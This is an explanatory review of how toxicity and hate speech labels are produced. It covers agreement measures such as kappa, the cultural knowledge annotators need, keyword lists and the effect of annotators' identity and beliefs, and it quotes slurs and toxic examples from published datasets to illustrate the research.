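# Cultural knowledge in labelling toxic language: annotators' backgrounds and group review within each language

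## What toxicity labels are and how agreement is measured

A toxicity label records a judgement about whether people are likely to take a piece of text or speech as rude, hateful, demeaning or threatening. Annotators judge individual comments, posts or audio clips, and developers use the labels to build and test software meant to recognise toxic language. The judgements depend heavily on what annotators know about a language, a place and its politics. A politician's nickname can be affectionate in one country and an insult in a neighbouring one, and a word that outsiders know only as a slur can be a greeting among friends. Annotators from different backgrounds therefore often label the same item differently. Many dataset compilers settle these differences by vote, some keep every label, and a few bring the speakers of one language together to discuss the items they disagree on.

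### What the labels are for

The best-known product of such labels is Perspective API, a free service that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for a short text. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective on benchmarks, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter toxic text out of training data for language models, 61 used it to grade the behaviour of language models, and 18 were critiques. A classifier that learns an error from its labels can therefore remove text from training data because of that error, and can also give a good grade to a language model that repeats it.

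Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the last day of service. Toxicity labels will still be needed after that. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) sort toxicity datasets into those for detecting toxic text, those for rewriting it as neutral text, and those for checking whether a language model continues a prompt in a toxic way.

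### Toxicity, offence and hate speech

Definitions of toxicity vary between datasets, and some datasets have none. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 71 used an existing definition, 41 used a new one and 23 had no definition. Many researchers have adopted Jigsaw's definition, which covers any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that would probably make others leave the conversation. Others use toxicity as an umbrella term. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses it to cover hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny and obscenity, among other things.

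Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people because of a group they belong to, such as an ethnicity, religion or gender. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar working definition, which also covers pejorative or discriminatory language, and notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. The UN definition excludes attacks on states, religious leaders or tenets of faith, however abusive.

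The sentence "You make me sick" is toxic by most definitions because it is rude. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, labels it non-hateful because it attacks a person, not a group. If the name of a protected group follows "you", the label changes to hateful. Whether the original sentence is offensive is a separate question, because it may offend nobody when said to a friend after a bad pun.

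Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) take this last distinction furthest in *Subjective Isms?*. They argue that offence is something an individual reader feels, while sexism or racism depends on the stereotypes that circulate in a culture. For example, they count the claim that "women need to be protected" as sexist because it rests on a stereotype, even though it is polite and many readers would take no offence. A dataset that defines toxicity by rudeness will tend to miss polite hate speech like this.

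### From a comment to a gold label

A clip from MuTox, a speech dataset in 30 languages, shows how an item gets its label. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset. Later that year, *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) relabelled its 1,954 English and Spanish test clips. The example is one of the Spanish clips, in which the speaker calls the human race "una raza de mierda" (a shitty race).

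The guidelines define toxicity as language "typically considered offensive, threatening, or harmful" and list four kinds: profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and language that bullies or threatens. The clip clearly contains profanity. Whether it is also hate speech is less clear, because the guidelines define hate speech as demeaning groups of people, and humanity is arguably a group. Three annotators with native-level Spanish each listen and choose "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say". An answer given by at least two of them is the majority vote, and it becomes the gold label unless someone objects on review. This clip was labelled toxic for profanity, with no particular group mentioned. A developer who trains or tests a classifier on gold labels sees only that answer, not how the three annotators reached it.

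Much disagreement can be lost at that step. Across the whole set, Bell and colleagues' three annotators agreed unanimously about toxicity on 66% of clips. Two of the three agreed on another 32%, and all three gave different answers on the remaining 2%. The team then discussed the clips that someone had flagged, in a separate group for each language, partly to share cultural knowledge. Such discussions are unusual: in Wang and colleagues' survey, only 8 datasets held meetings to settle disagreements, while 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra annotators, and 9 discarded the disputed items. Wang and colleagues point out that a majority vote makes sense only if there is a true label and the annotators' consensus reflects it.

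Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme behind Jigsaw's Perspective service joined these two conditions with "or", so a comment needed to meet only one. The labels used to train Perspective therefore followed a broader definition than the one its users read.

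### Who the annotator is and what the annotator knows

Garg and colleagues describe annotation as a function that takes a set of posts and a set of guidelines and returns labels. Their notation leaves out the annotator, although they stress in the same survey how much depends on annotators' awareness of existing discrimination and current politics. The notation omits two different things, which researchers often confuse.

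Positionality is an annotator's social position, experience and beliefs, as they bear on the labels given. Shared context is the knowledge of words, events, groups and taboos that an annotator has in common with the speaker and the audience. In another of Bell and colleagues' Spanish clips, someone says that a party unnamed in the clip "creó este monstruo en el Medio Oriente" (created this monster in the Middle East). The annotators could not work out what the monster was. The right label would depend on whether the speaker meant a state, an armed group or a people, and knowing the annotators' age, gender or religion would not settle that.

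The two are linked, because people who have lived as members of a group tend to know the language others use against it, but the link is loose. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) give some evidence of this in *Activating the Annotator*. They asked 104 people in Canada and the United States to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. The half with direct experience of the topic found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from everyone else's. Ratings did shift when participants first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the theme. The average rating was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it.

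Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They reply that ratings also became more varied, whereas a shared guess would have made them more similar. The argument is reasonable, though the study is small. If the argument holds, a demographic form filled in at recruitment is a poor record of the knowledge that annotators use.

### Two kinds of guideline

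The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the annotators were trying to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one fixed rule whether or not they agree with it. A platform needs this when it trains a classifier to enforce its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators report their own judgement, much as they would in a survey.

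When annotators disagree under a prescriptive scheme, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear, and the dataset's makers should find out which. A descriptive scheme is meant to record how opinions differ, so merging the answers into one gold label loses that information. Annotators still make mistakes under a descriptive scheme, but these are harder to spot because nothing in the data distinguishes a mistake from an unusual opinion.

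Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with three groups of 20 annotators:

- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed 73.9% of the time.
- The prescriptive group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to hand, and agreed 93.7% of the time.
- A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time.

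Annotators in the control group, who were given only a definition of hate speech, disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal feelings. Many real datasets are labelled under similar conditions. The original MuTox guidelines, for example, list the types of toxicity to look for but leave the final decision to each annotator's "personal interpretation". Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground because the resulting labels neither follow a single rule nor capture a range of views.

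Cercas Curry and colleagues raise a different objection to the descriptive approach. They argue that if racism is a matter of social norms, an annotator who fails to recognise a racist trope lacks relevant experience rather than holding a valid alternative view. A majority of such annotators can outvote the one who has that experience. Annotators may therefore disagree because one of them knows something the others don't, as well as because someone broke a rule or because their opinions differ. This third explanation matters most for labels that depend on local knowledge, and counting votes cannot identify it.

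### Kappa

Researchers usually report agreement as a single number. Raw percentages flatter a dataset in which most items are harmless, because two people who marked everything non-toxic without reading it would agree perfectly. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

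A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The difficulty lies in deciding what chance would produce. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, label 100 comments as follows:

| | B: toxic | B: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: non-toxic** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Cohen's kappa, the standard version for two annotators, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. Each labelled 10% of the comments "toxic" and 90% "non-toxic". Two people labelling at random at those rates would both say "non-toxic" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the comments and both say "toxic" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

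The free-marginal version ignores those rates and treats every label as equally likely. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.80. On the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and that researchers still quote, the first figure is "moderate" and the second "substantial", although both describe the same annotations.

Both figures are calculated correctly. Cohen's version is low because toxic comments are rare here. It would also be 0.80 if the annotators had agreed on 45 toxic and 45 non-toxic comments and disagreed on the other ten, with each annotator calling five of those toxic. The free-marginal version is not affected by how rare toxic comments are, so its score of 0.80 does not show that the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 comments that at least one of them called toxic. It also depends on how many labels are available.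 Adding a "cannot say" button that neither annotator ever used would lower chance agreement to a third and raise kappa to 0.85.

With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the whole group's label rates and so behaves much like Cohen's. Röttger and colleagues' three groups have Fleiss' kappas of 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. If their percentages are averages over pairs of annotators, the free-marginal formula would give 0.48, 0.87 and 0.45 for the same answers. Kappas from datasets that use different versions therefore cannot be compared. For example, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) report Fleiss' kappas of 0.32 to 0.60 for toxicity in *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages. We cannot tell from these whether their annotators agreed more or less than those of AfriHate, a collection in African languages with free-marginal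 kappas.

Even with the same version of a measure, the choice of items can affect the score more than anything else. The *HateCheck* annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 on sentences written to have one clear answer. Munir and colleagues chose posts that they expected people to judge differently depending on their experience. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.07 with the preliminary conversation and 0.11 without it. They say that such values should not count as estimates of reliability.

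High agreement does not show that the labels are right, because kappa compares annotators only with one another. Munir and colleagues wrote their posts so that a reader who didn't know the surrounding discourse would see an ordinary policy concern or cultural remark. A team of only such readers could label every post harmless and agree almost perfectly. Hartmann and colleagues find the same weakness in tests of the classifier Perspective, where the toxicity benchmarks were usually labelled under the annotation scheme behind its own training data. A good score on these benchmarks shows that the classifier has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Outsiders often cannot check whether a high kappa came from a uniform team, since 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey give no demographic information about their annotators.

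## The cultural knowledge an annotator needs

Besides fluency, annotators need to know where a word becomes more or less offensive, what people call the groups around them, what has happened in local politics and which subjects are taboo. Without this knowledge, they may miss an insult or see one that isn't there. Some will notice that they don't understand a text and report it, if the task allows it.

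### Words, names and events

The Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria, but in the south it can be an insult. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) give this example in *AfriHate*, a collection of tweets in 15 African languages. When they first searched for Hausa tweets containing hateful and abusive keywords, most of the results were neutral because the keywords had different meanings in different regions. An annotator who knows only one meaning of "aboki" could miss an insult or label a friendly greeting as abusive.

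Names for local groups can be harder, because some look like praise. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023), in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, collected slurs and group names from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya in a list called HATELEXICON. "Goldstücke" (gold pieces) is a contemptuous German word for refugees, and in India "peaceful" can be a slur for Muslims. An outsider would probably read either as a compliment. The Kenyan entry "foreskin" is an insult for uncircumcised members of the Luo, an ethnic group, and an annotator who doesn't know this would label it as vulgar and miss the hate speech.

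HATELEXICON lists the German word "Schwule" (gays) as both a group name and a slur, because gay people use it to describe themselves and others use it against them. Members of a targeted group use reclaimed slurs like this one among themselves without hostile meaning. An annotator who knows only the hostile use will label a gay man's remark about his own life as hate speech. The annotator must work out who is speaking, and even then members of the group may disagree about whether the word is acceptable.

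Annotators also need to know political history. A Nigerian Pidgin tweet in *AfriHate* reads "Now that he is dead, do you have your Biafra?" and ends by calling the reader a senseless fool. Biafra was the state that broke away from Nigeria in 1967 and lost the war that followed, and separatists still use the name. The annotators labelled the tweet abusive rather than hateful. Any reader can see that "senseless fool" is abusive, but someone who had never heard of Biafra would not know to ask whether the tweet was also an attack on the Igbo, the people most closely associated with Biafra.

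A taboo can make a sentence risky even when it contains no rude words. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of toxic prompts for language models in 28 languages, includes an example from Thailand: "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" Thais hold the royal family in high regard, and criticism of it can have legal consequences. Outsiders would see a civics question, but a Thai annotator would see that an answer could easily cause offence. Knowing about the taboo doesn't settle the label, though, because a Thai annotator who objects to it may refuse to call the question toxic.

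An annotator has to understand both sides of an analogy. *AfriHate* includes a Tigrinya tweet whose writer asks whether Tigrayans have no man like Bismarck, who unified Germany. The annotators labelled it as hate speech against an ethnic group, presumably because it taunts Tigrayans for lacking a leader who could unite them. A reader who knew about Bismarck but not about Ethiopian politics could mistake it for a question about history.

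Annotators seldom report that they don't understand. In *MuTox*, the speech dataset with a "Cannot say" option, they chose it for 547 of 20,000 English clips and 391 of 20,000 Spanish ones, or 2 to 3%, and some of those clips may simply have been hard to hear. The option helps when annotators can tell that they lack context, as with the remark about the unnamed "monster" in the Middle East, but not with "peaceful", because an annotator who doesn't know the word is used as a slur has no reason to think they are missing anything.

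### Indian annotators and American sarcasm

Sarcasm also depends on shared context, and researchers have compared insiders' and outsiders' labels more directly for sarcasm than for toxicity. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) gave two Indian linguists two sets of posts that American annotators had already labelled. One set had 2,278 tweets, 506 of them sarcastic, and the other had 5,854 discussion forum posts, 742 of them sarcastic. The linguists were women over 50 who had each spent more than 8,000 hours annotating English but knew American culture only from international news.

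| Who is compared | Kappa, tweets | Kappa, forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two Indian annotators | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| First Indian annotator and the American labels | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second Indian annotator and the American labels | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| American annotators among themselves | 0.81 | not reported |

The Indian annotators agreed with each other more than with the Americans, though on tweets the Americans had the highest agreement among themselves. The Indian annotators' difficulties often came from specific gaps in cultural knowledge. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman whose feeding tube became the subject of a national political dispute in the United States, before they could understand a remark about how grateful she must be to President Bush. They took a question about how "gun free zones" were working out as sincere. And they weren't sure that "Suns out and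 I'm working, #yay" was sarcastic, because people in India wouldn't necessarily be sorry to miss a sunny day.

On the tweets, the annotators saw sarcasm that wasn't there more often than they missed real sarcasm. The first annotator called about 22% of the non-sarcastic tweets sarcastic and missed about 15% of the sarcastic ones. Since most of the tweets were not sarcastic, this annotator had nearly 400 false alarms and fewer than 80 misses. The annotators told the researchers that they had become suspicious of every sentence. On the longer forum posts, the first annotator missed a third of the sarcasm and the second missed more than half. Joshi and colleagues attribute these misses to sarcasm occupying only a small part of a long post.

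Nationality does not explain all of this. The two Indian annotators had the same profession and similar ages, yet their kappas with the American forum labels were 0.57 and 0.29. Sarcasm is also hard to label in studies that don't compare cultures. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for sarcasm in online debates, compared with 0.68 for whether one post disagreed with another.

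The American labels may not be right either. *iSarcasm* (2019) argues that a third party from any culture may miss what the writer intended. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, avoided this problem by using 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had marked them as sarcastic or not. They then collected five labels per sentence from a group of 22 Arabic speakers. Annotators generally did best on sentences in their own dialect or in Egyptian, which nearly all of them knew. They also usually did better when they had correctly identified the dialect. However, some did better on dialects they said they didn't know, and Abu Farha and Magdy suspect that they were either guessing or underestimating their knowledge. The comparisons between dialects are rough because the group included only one Gulf speaker and four speakers of North African dialects.

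Abu Farha and Magdy recommend recruiting native speakers of each dialect. Some researchers now recruit native speakers for varieties of English too. *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, used only native speakers of each variety to annotate it.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether training on the outsiders' labels produced worse classifiers. They trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the American labels, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the outsiders' labels, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on tweets and from 0.73 to 0.67 on forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant, and they conclude that the outsiders' difficulties did little harm. That seems too generous, since both scores fell. The classifiers also looked only at which words a post contained, so they couldn't learn why a remark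 about Terri Schiavo is sarcastic, however good the labels were.

### Local experts and students in Chicago

A wrong label does more harm when it concerns threats. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, studied 1,851 tweets with pictures, posted by 173 users connected to a Chicago gang member who had died in 2014. They wanted to build software to detect aggression and grief among young people in gangs. They knew that outsiders could do damage here and mention a case in New York where misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

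Two pairs of annotators labelled every tweet. A local violence prevention organisation chose the first pair, the experts, who were a man and a woman in their twenties who knew the area, its gangs and its slang. The researchers did not tell them what counted as aggression because they wanted to learn that from the experts. The other two annotators were master's students in social work, one Black and one white, who had worked with young people of colour. They learned about the area's geography and gang rivalries, spent a week following 20 of the users on Twitter, and practised on 100 posts before they began.

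| Share of tweets given each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The pairs differed sharply only on aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about it, the experts saw aggression and the other pair did not. Much of the disagreement involved hand gestures, which appeared in 572 of the tweets. The pairs disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets, but on 42% of those with a hand gesture. The experts distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect.

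Neither student treated gestures as a sign of aggression, so gestures caused no disagreement between them and they never noticed this problem. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more annotators without local knowledge would probably not have revealed it. Anyone choosing a team by raw agreement, the usual check on quality, would have chosen the students. They disagreed with each other about aggression on 5.7% of tweets, and the experts on 13.4%, but the students agreed more mainly because they so rarely used the label. On a correlation measure, the experts scored higher, at 0.54 to the students' 0.23.

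The students also applied labels where they didn't belong. When a picture showed a joint and the two pairs disagreed about substance use, in about 95% of cases the students had applied the label and the experts had not. One source of confusion was "asl", which in these tweets was a phonetic spelling of "as hell".

Knowledge does not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could get someone they knew killed. The students may have labelled fewer because they feared reinforcing stereotypes about Black teenagers. The experts also admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. Interviews with the experts are better evidence of what they knew than the percentages are. One expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the picture as loss. Both experts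 recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed.

### Writing the knowledge down

HATELEXICON was an attempt to record what insiders know so that developers could use it. Maronikolakis and colleagues hired three people in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya. Each person suggested slurs, names of targeted groups and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts, with short explanations. The others from the same country then checked these suggestions. The lexicon contains 261 terms, 116 of them from Kenya.

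Researchers can use the list to check what a classifier has learned. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that, of the ten words that most influenced an earlier classifier's decisions about Indian posts, five were names of groups and two were slurs. A classifier that relies on group names may label an ordinary post about Muslims as hateful.

They also used the list to choose training examples for few-shot classifiers, which learn from a few dozen labelled posts. They picked smaller sets from 128 German and 128 Hindi posts, either at random or by taking posts with words from HATELEXICON first. They tested the classifiers on a multilingual version of the *HateCheck* sentences. The scores are F1, which balances missed hate speech against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

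| Training posts | German F1 | Hindi F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 chosen at random | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 96 chosen with HATELEXICON | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| All 128 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The Hindi gain is more convincing. In German, the difference was smaller than the variation between random sets, and with only 32 training posts, using the lexicon lowered the score from 0.49 with random choice to 0.42. All of these scores were low, and the classifiers were small even for 2023.

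It is also unclear how much of the gain came from cultural knowledge. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that the lexicon tended to select clearer posts and leave out noise, such as a tweet labelled hateful that contained only an account name. Any filter that removed empty tweets might have helped. They also added 32 posts to the sets of 96 they had chosen with the lexicon. Adding posts with HATELEXICON words raised the scores to 0.59 in German and 0.55 in Hindi, while adding random posts gave 0.56 and 0.51. This suggests the words themselves helped, though again the effect was small.

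### What word lists miss

HATELEXICON guided the choice of examples that people had already labelled. Flagging any text that contains a listed word, without using annotators, would be much cheaper. Toxicity-200, a set of lists of toxic words and short phrases in 200 languages, makes this easy to try. It comes from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta machine translation project that created the lists to catch insults a translation system had added by mistake. Professional translators worked from an English list and could add about forty local items. The median list has 143 entries.

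De Wynter and colleagues used Toxicity-200 as a baseline for their corpus, flagging a prompt if it contained any listed word. This flagged an average of 24.3% of the toxic prompts per language, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. These figures somewhat understate how well the lists detect toxicity, because most of the prompts came from the openings of English sentences on Reddit, and the team had chosen half of these because the sentence turned toxic only later.

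Each language except English also had 50 to 100 prompts written or collected to reflect its own culture. The rate for these prompts was 8% lower on average, which apparently means eight percentage points. The gap is partly due to the design, because the writers had to avoid profanity that a simple word search would catch. Given that rule, the gap is surprisingly small. The lists still matched at least a sixth or so of the culture-specific prompts. Some of these may have come from existing datasets that the team used to fill out the Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese sets, since those datasets may not have followed the rule. Others may have contained harmless uses of a listed word.

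The *No Language Left Behind* team found a similar result when it ran the lists on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, in English and in machine translation. The English list found 71% of the toxic comments, while the average across the other languages with reasonably good translations was 23%. The second figure is only a rough guide, because translation may have removed some of the toxicity. The team acknowledges that nearly all the lists began as translations from mostly American English, and that some translators supplied equivalents for terms that had none. It warns against assuming that the lists are suitable for moderating content.

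Better lists would fix some of these failures. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) notes that lists often include some forms of a word but omit others, such as a plural or a verb ending. Native speakers can fill those gaps. Ambiguous words are harder to handle, since adding "aboki" or "peaceful" to a list would flag every harmless use. *No Language Left Behind* reports diminishing returns from trying to replace such words with short, less ambiguous phrases. In HATELEXICON, at least 24 of the 50 German entries belong to more than one category, so the people who knew these words best could not tell from the words alone whether they were slurs.

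A word list cannot catch the Thai question about monarchs or the tweet about Bismarck, because neither contains a toxic word. *MuTox* shows the same limit in speech, where a word-list detector found more than 80% of the clips with profanity but struggled with hate speech and threats of violence. Muhammad and colleagues report that keyword moderation in the Global South has censored harmless posts while large campaigns against minorities went unnoticed.

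Word lists also affect annotators' labels. The *MuTox* team pointed its annotators to Toxicity-200 to help them decide more quickly which words were toxic. For 28 of the 30 languages, the team also found many of the clips by searching for listed words, so an insult that contained none of them was less likely to reach an annotator.

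## Annotators' identity and beliefs within one country

Annotators who share a language and a country can still label the same post differently. Most research on this has used American annotators and English posts, and has looked for differences by race, gender, age and political belief. Several studies between 2019 and 2023 reported such differences. A stricter analysis in 2026 found that some of the evidence was weaker than it had seemed, because a few unusual annotators can make a whole group appear to differ.

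### African American English

In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave the first version a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. They suspected that the error began with the annotators, so they took two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and used software to estimate from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

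The correlations alone don't show that annotators were at fault, because the compilers of the smaller collection found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, which may have picked out unusually offensive tweets in the dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets with three groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect the software had inferred, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives their answers for tweets in African American English.

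| What the workers had | "Yes", could offend anyone | "Yes", offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on workers' own offence. A single piece of context changed the labels even though the makeup of the workers, about three quarters of whom were white, stayed the same. Some of the bias may therefore have come from missing knowledge, which is easier to supply than a different life history. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to avoid seeming prejudiced may have answered more cautiously once race was mentioned. The experiment also had no correct labels for comparison, so fewer "offensive" labels are an improvement only if the tweets were harmless. The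 study assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

### Racist beliefs, politics and race

A later study measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were vulgar but otherwise harmless, five were in African American English and five were anti-Black. Of the participants, 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. They also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including one on racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

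| Correlation with ratings of racism | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significant) |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in ratings of the African American English posts. The study's best-known finding is that people with racist beliefs see too little racism in anti-Black posts and too much in African American English. This experiment supports the claim about anti-Black posts much better than the claim about African American English.

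Participants' race mattered less to their ratings than their beliefs did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found African American English. For vulgar posts, attachment to traditional values best predicted the ratings, with a correlation of 0.25.

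The strongest correlation is partly due to the choice of posts. One of the anti-Black posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the view that the questionnaire on racist beliefs measured. People who share that view will score highly on the questionnaire and are unlikely to call the post racist, so a small correlation would have been surprising. The result still matters, because annotators who agree with a racist post are a real problem for a dataset.

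Sap and colleagues then imitated an ordinary annotation project in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing the form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Annotators' race again had no detectable effect on ratings of posts in African American English. A project that balanced its annotators by race but ignored their politics would have missed the trait that affected these ratings more.

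### African American, LGBTQ and control raters

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each of 25,500 news comments received five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500 ratings across the three pools. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

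The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are small. For example, if the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean the control pool called about 19% toxic. The gap is wider for threats, where all the pools seldom disagreed much on any one comment.

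The pools disagreed sharply on some comments, however. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. The control pool's rating was higher in about half of these cases, so the differences largely cancelled out in the overall odds. One comment sarcastically said that someone was not "brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. These two pools reversed positions on a comment that pointed out that a killer was Black and his victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'". Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. The control raters may have reacted to the mention of race or sexuality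 and missed who the remark was aimed at.

Goyal and colleagues took these examples from the hundred comments with the largest gaps, so they illustrate the disagreements but don't show how common they are. With only five raters from each pool, some gaps of a full point would occur by chance even if all ten raters came from the same pool. They also stress that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. But they had chosen two thirds of all the comments because they mentioned an identity, so 71% is only slightly above the overall rate. Their advice to use raters from the groups concerned when a comment mentions identity is sensible, but these figures support it less strongly than Goyal and colleagues suggest.

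### A baseline for each annotator

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset meant to give a more representative picture. Its annotators were recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. In its offensiveness part, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5, producing 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Many of the comments were borderline cases, where Pei and Jurgens expected background to matter most.

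Pei and Jurgens found that, compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, white annotators 0.10 points lower, and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. Pei and Jurgens concluded that a classifier trained on white annotators' labels might underestimate how offensive Black and Asian people find a comment.

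These estimates came from a mixed-effects model, which divides each rating into parts. In its full form, the rating that annotator *j* gives to comment *i* is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta x_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $\mu$ is the average rating.
- $\beta x_j$ is the combined effect of the annotator's traits, such as race and age.
- $u_i$ is the comment's baseline, meaning how much more or less offensive than average everyone finds it.
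- $v_j$ is the annotator's baseline, meaning how strictly this person rates everything, beyond what their traits predict.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

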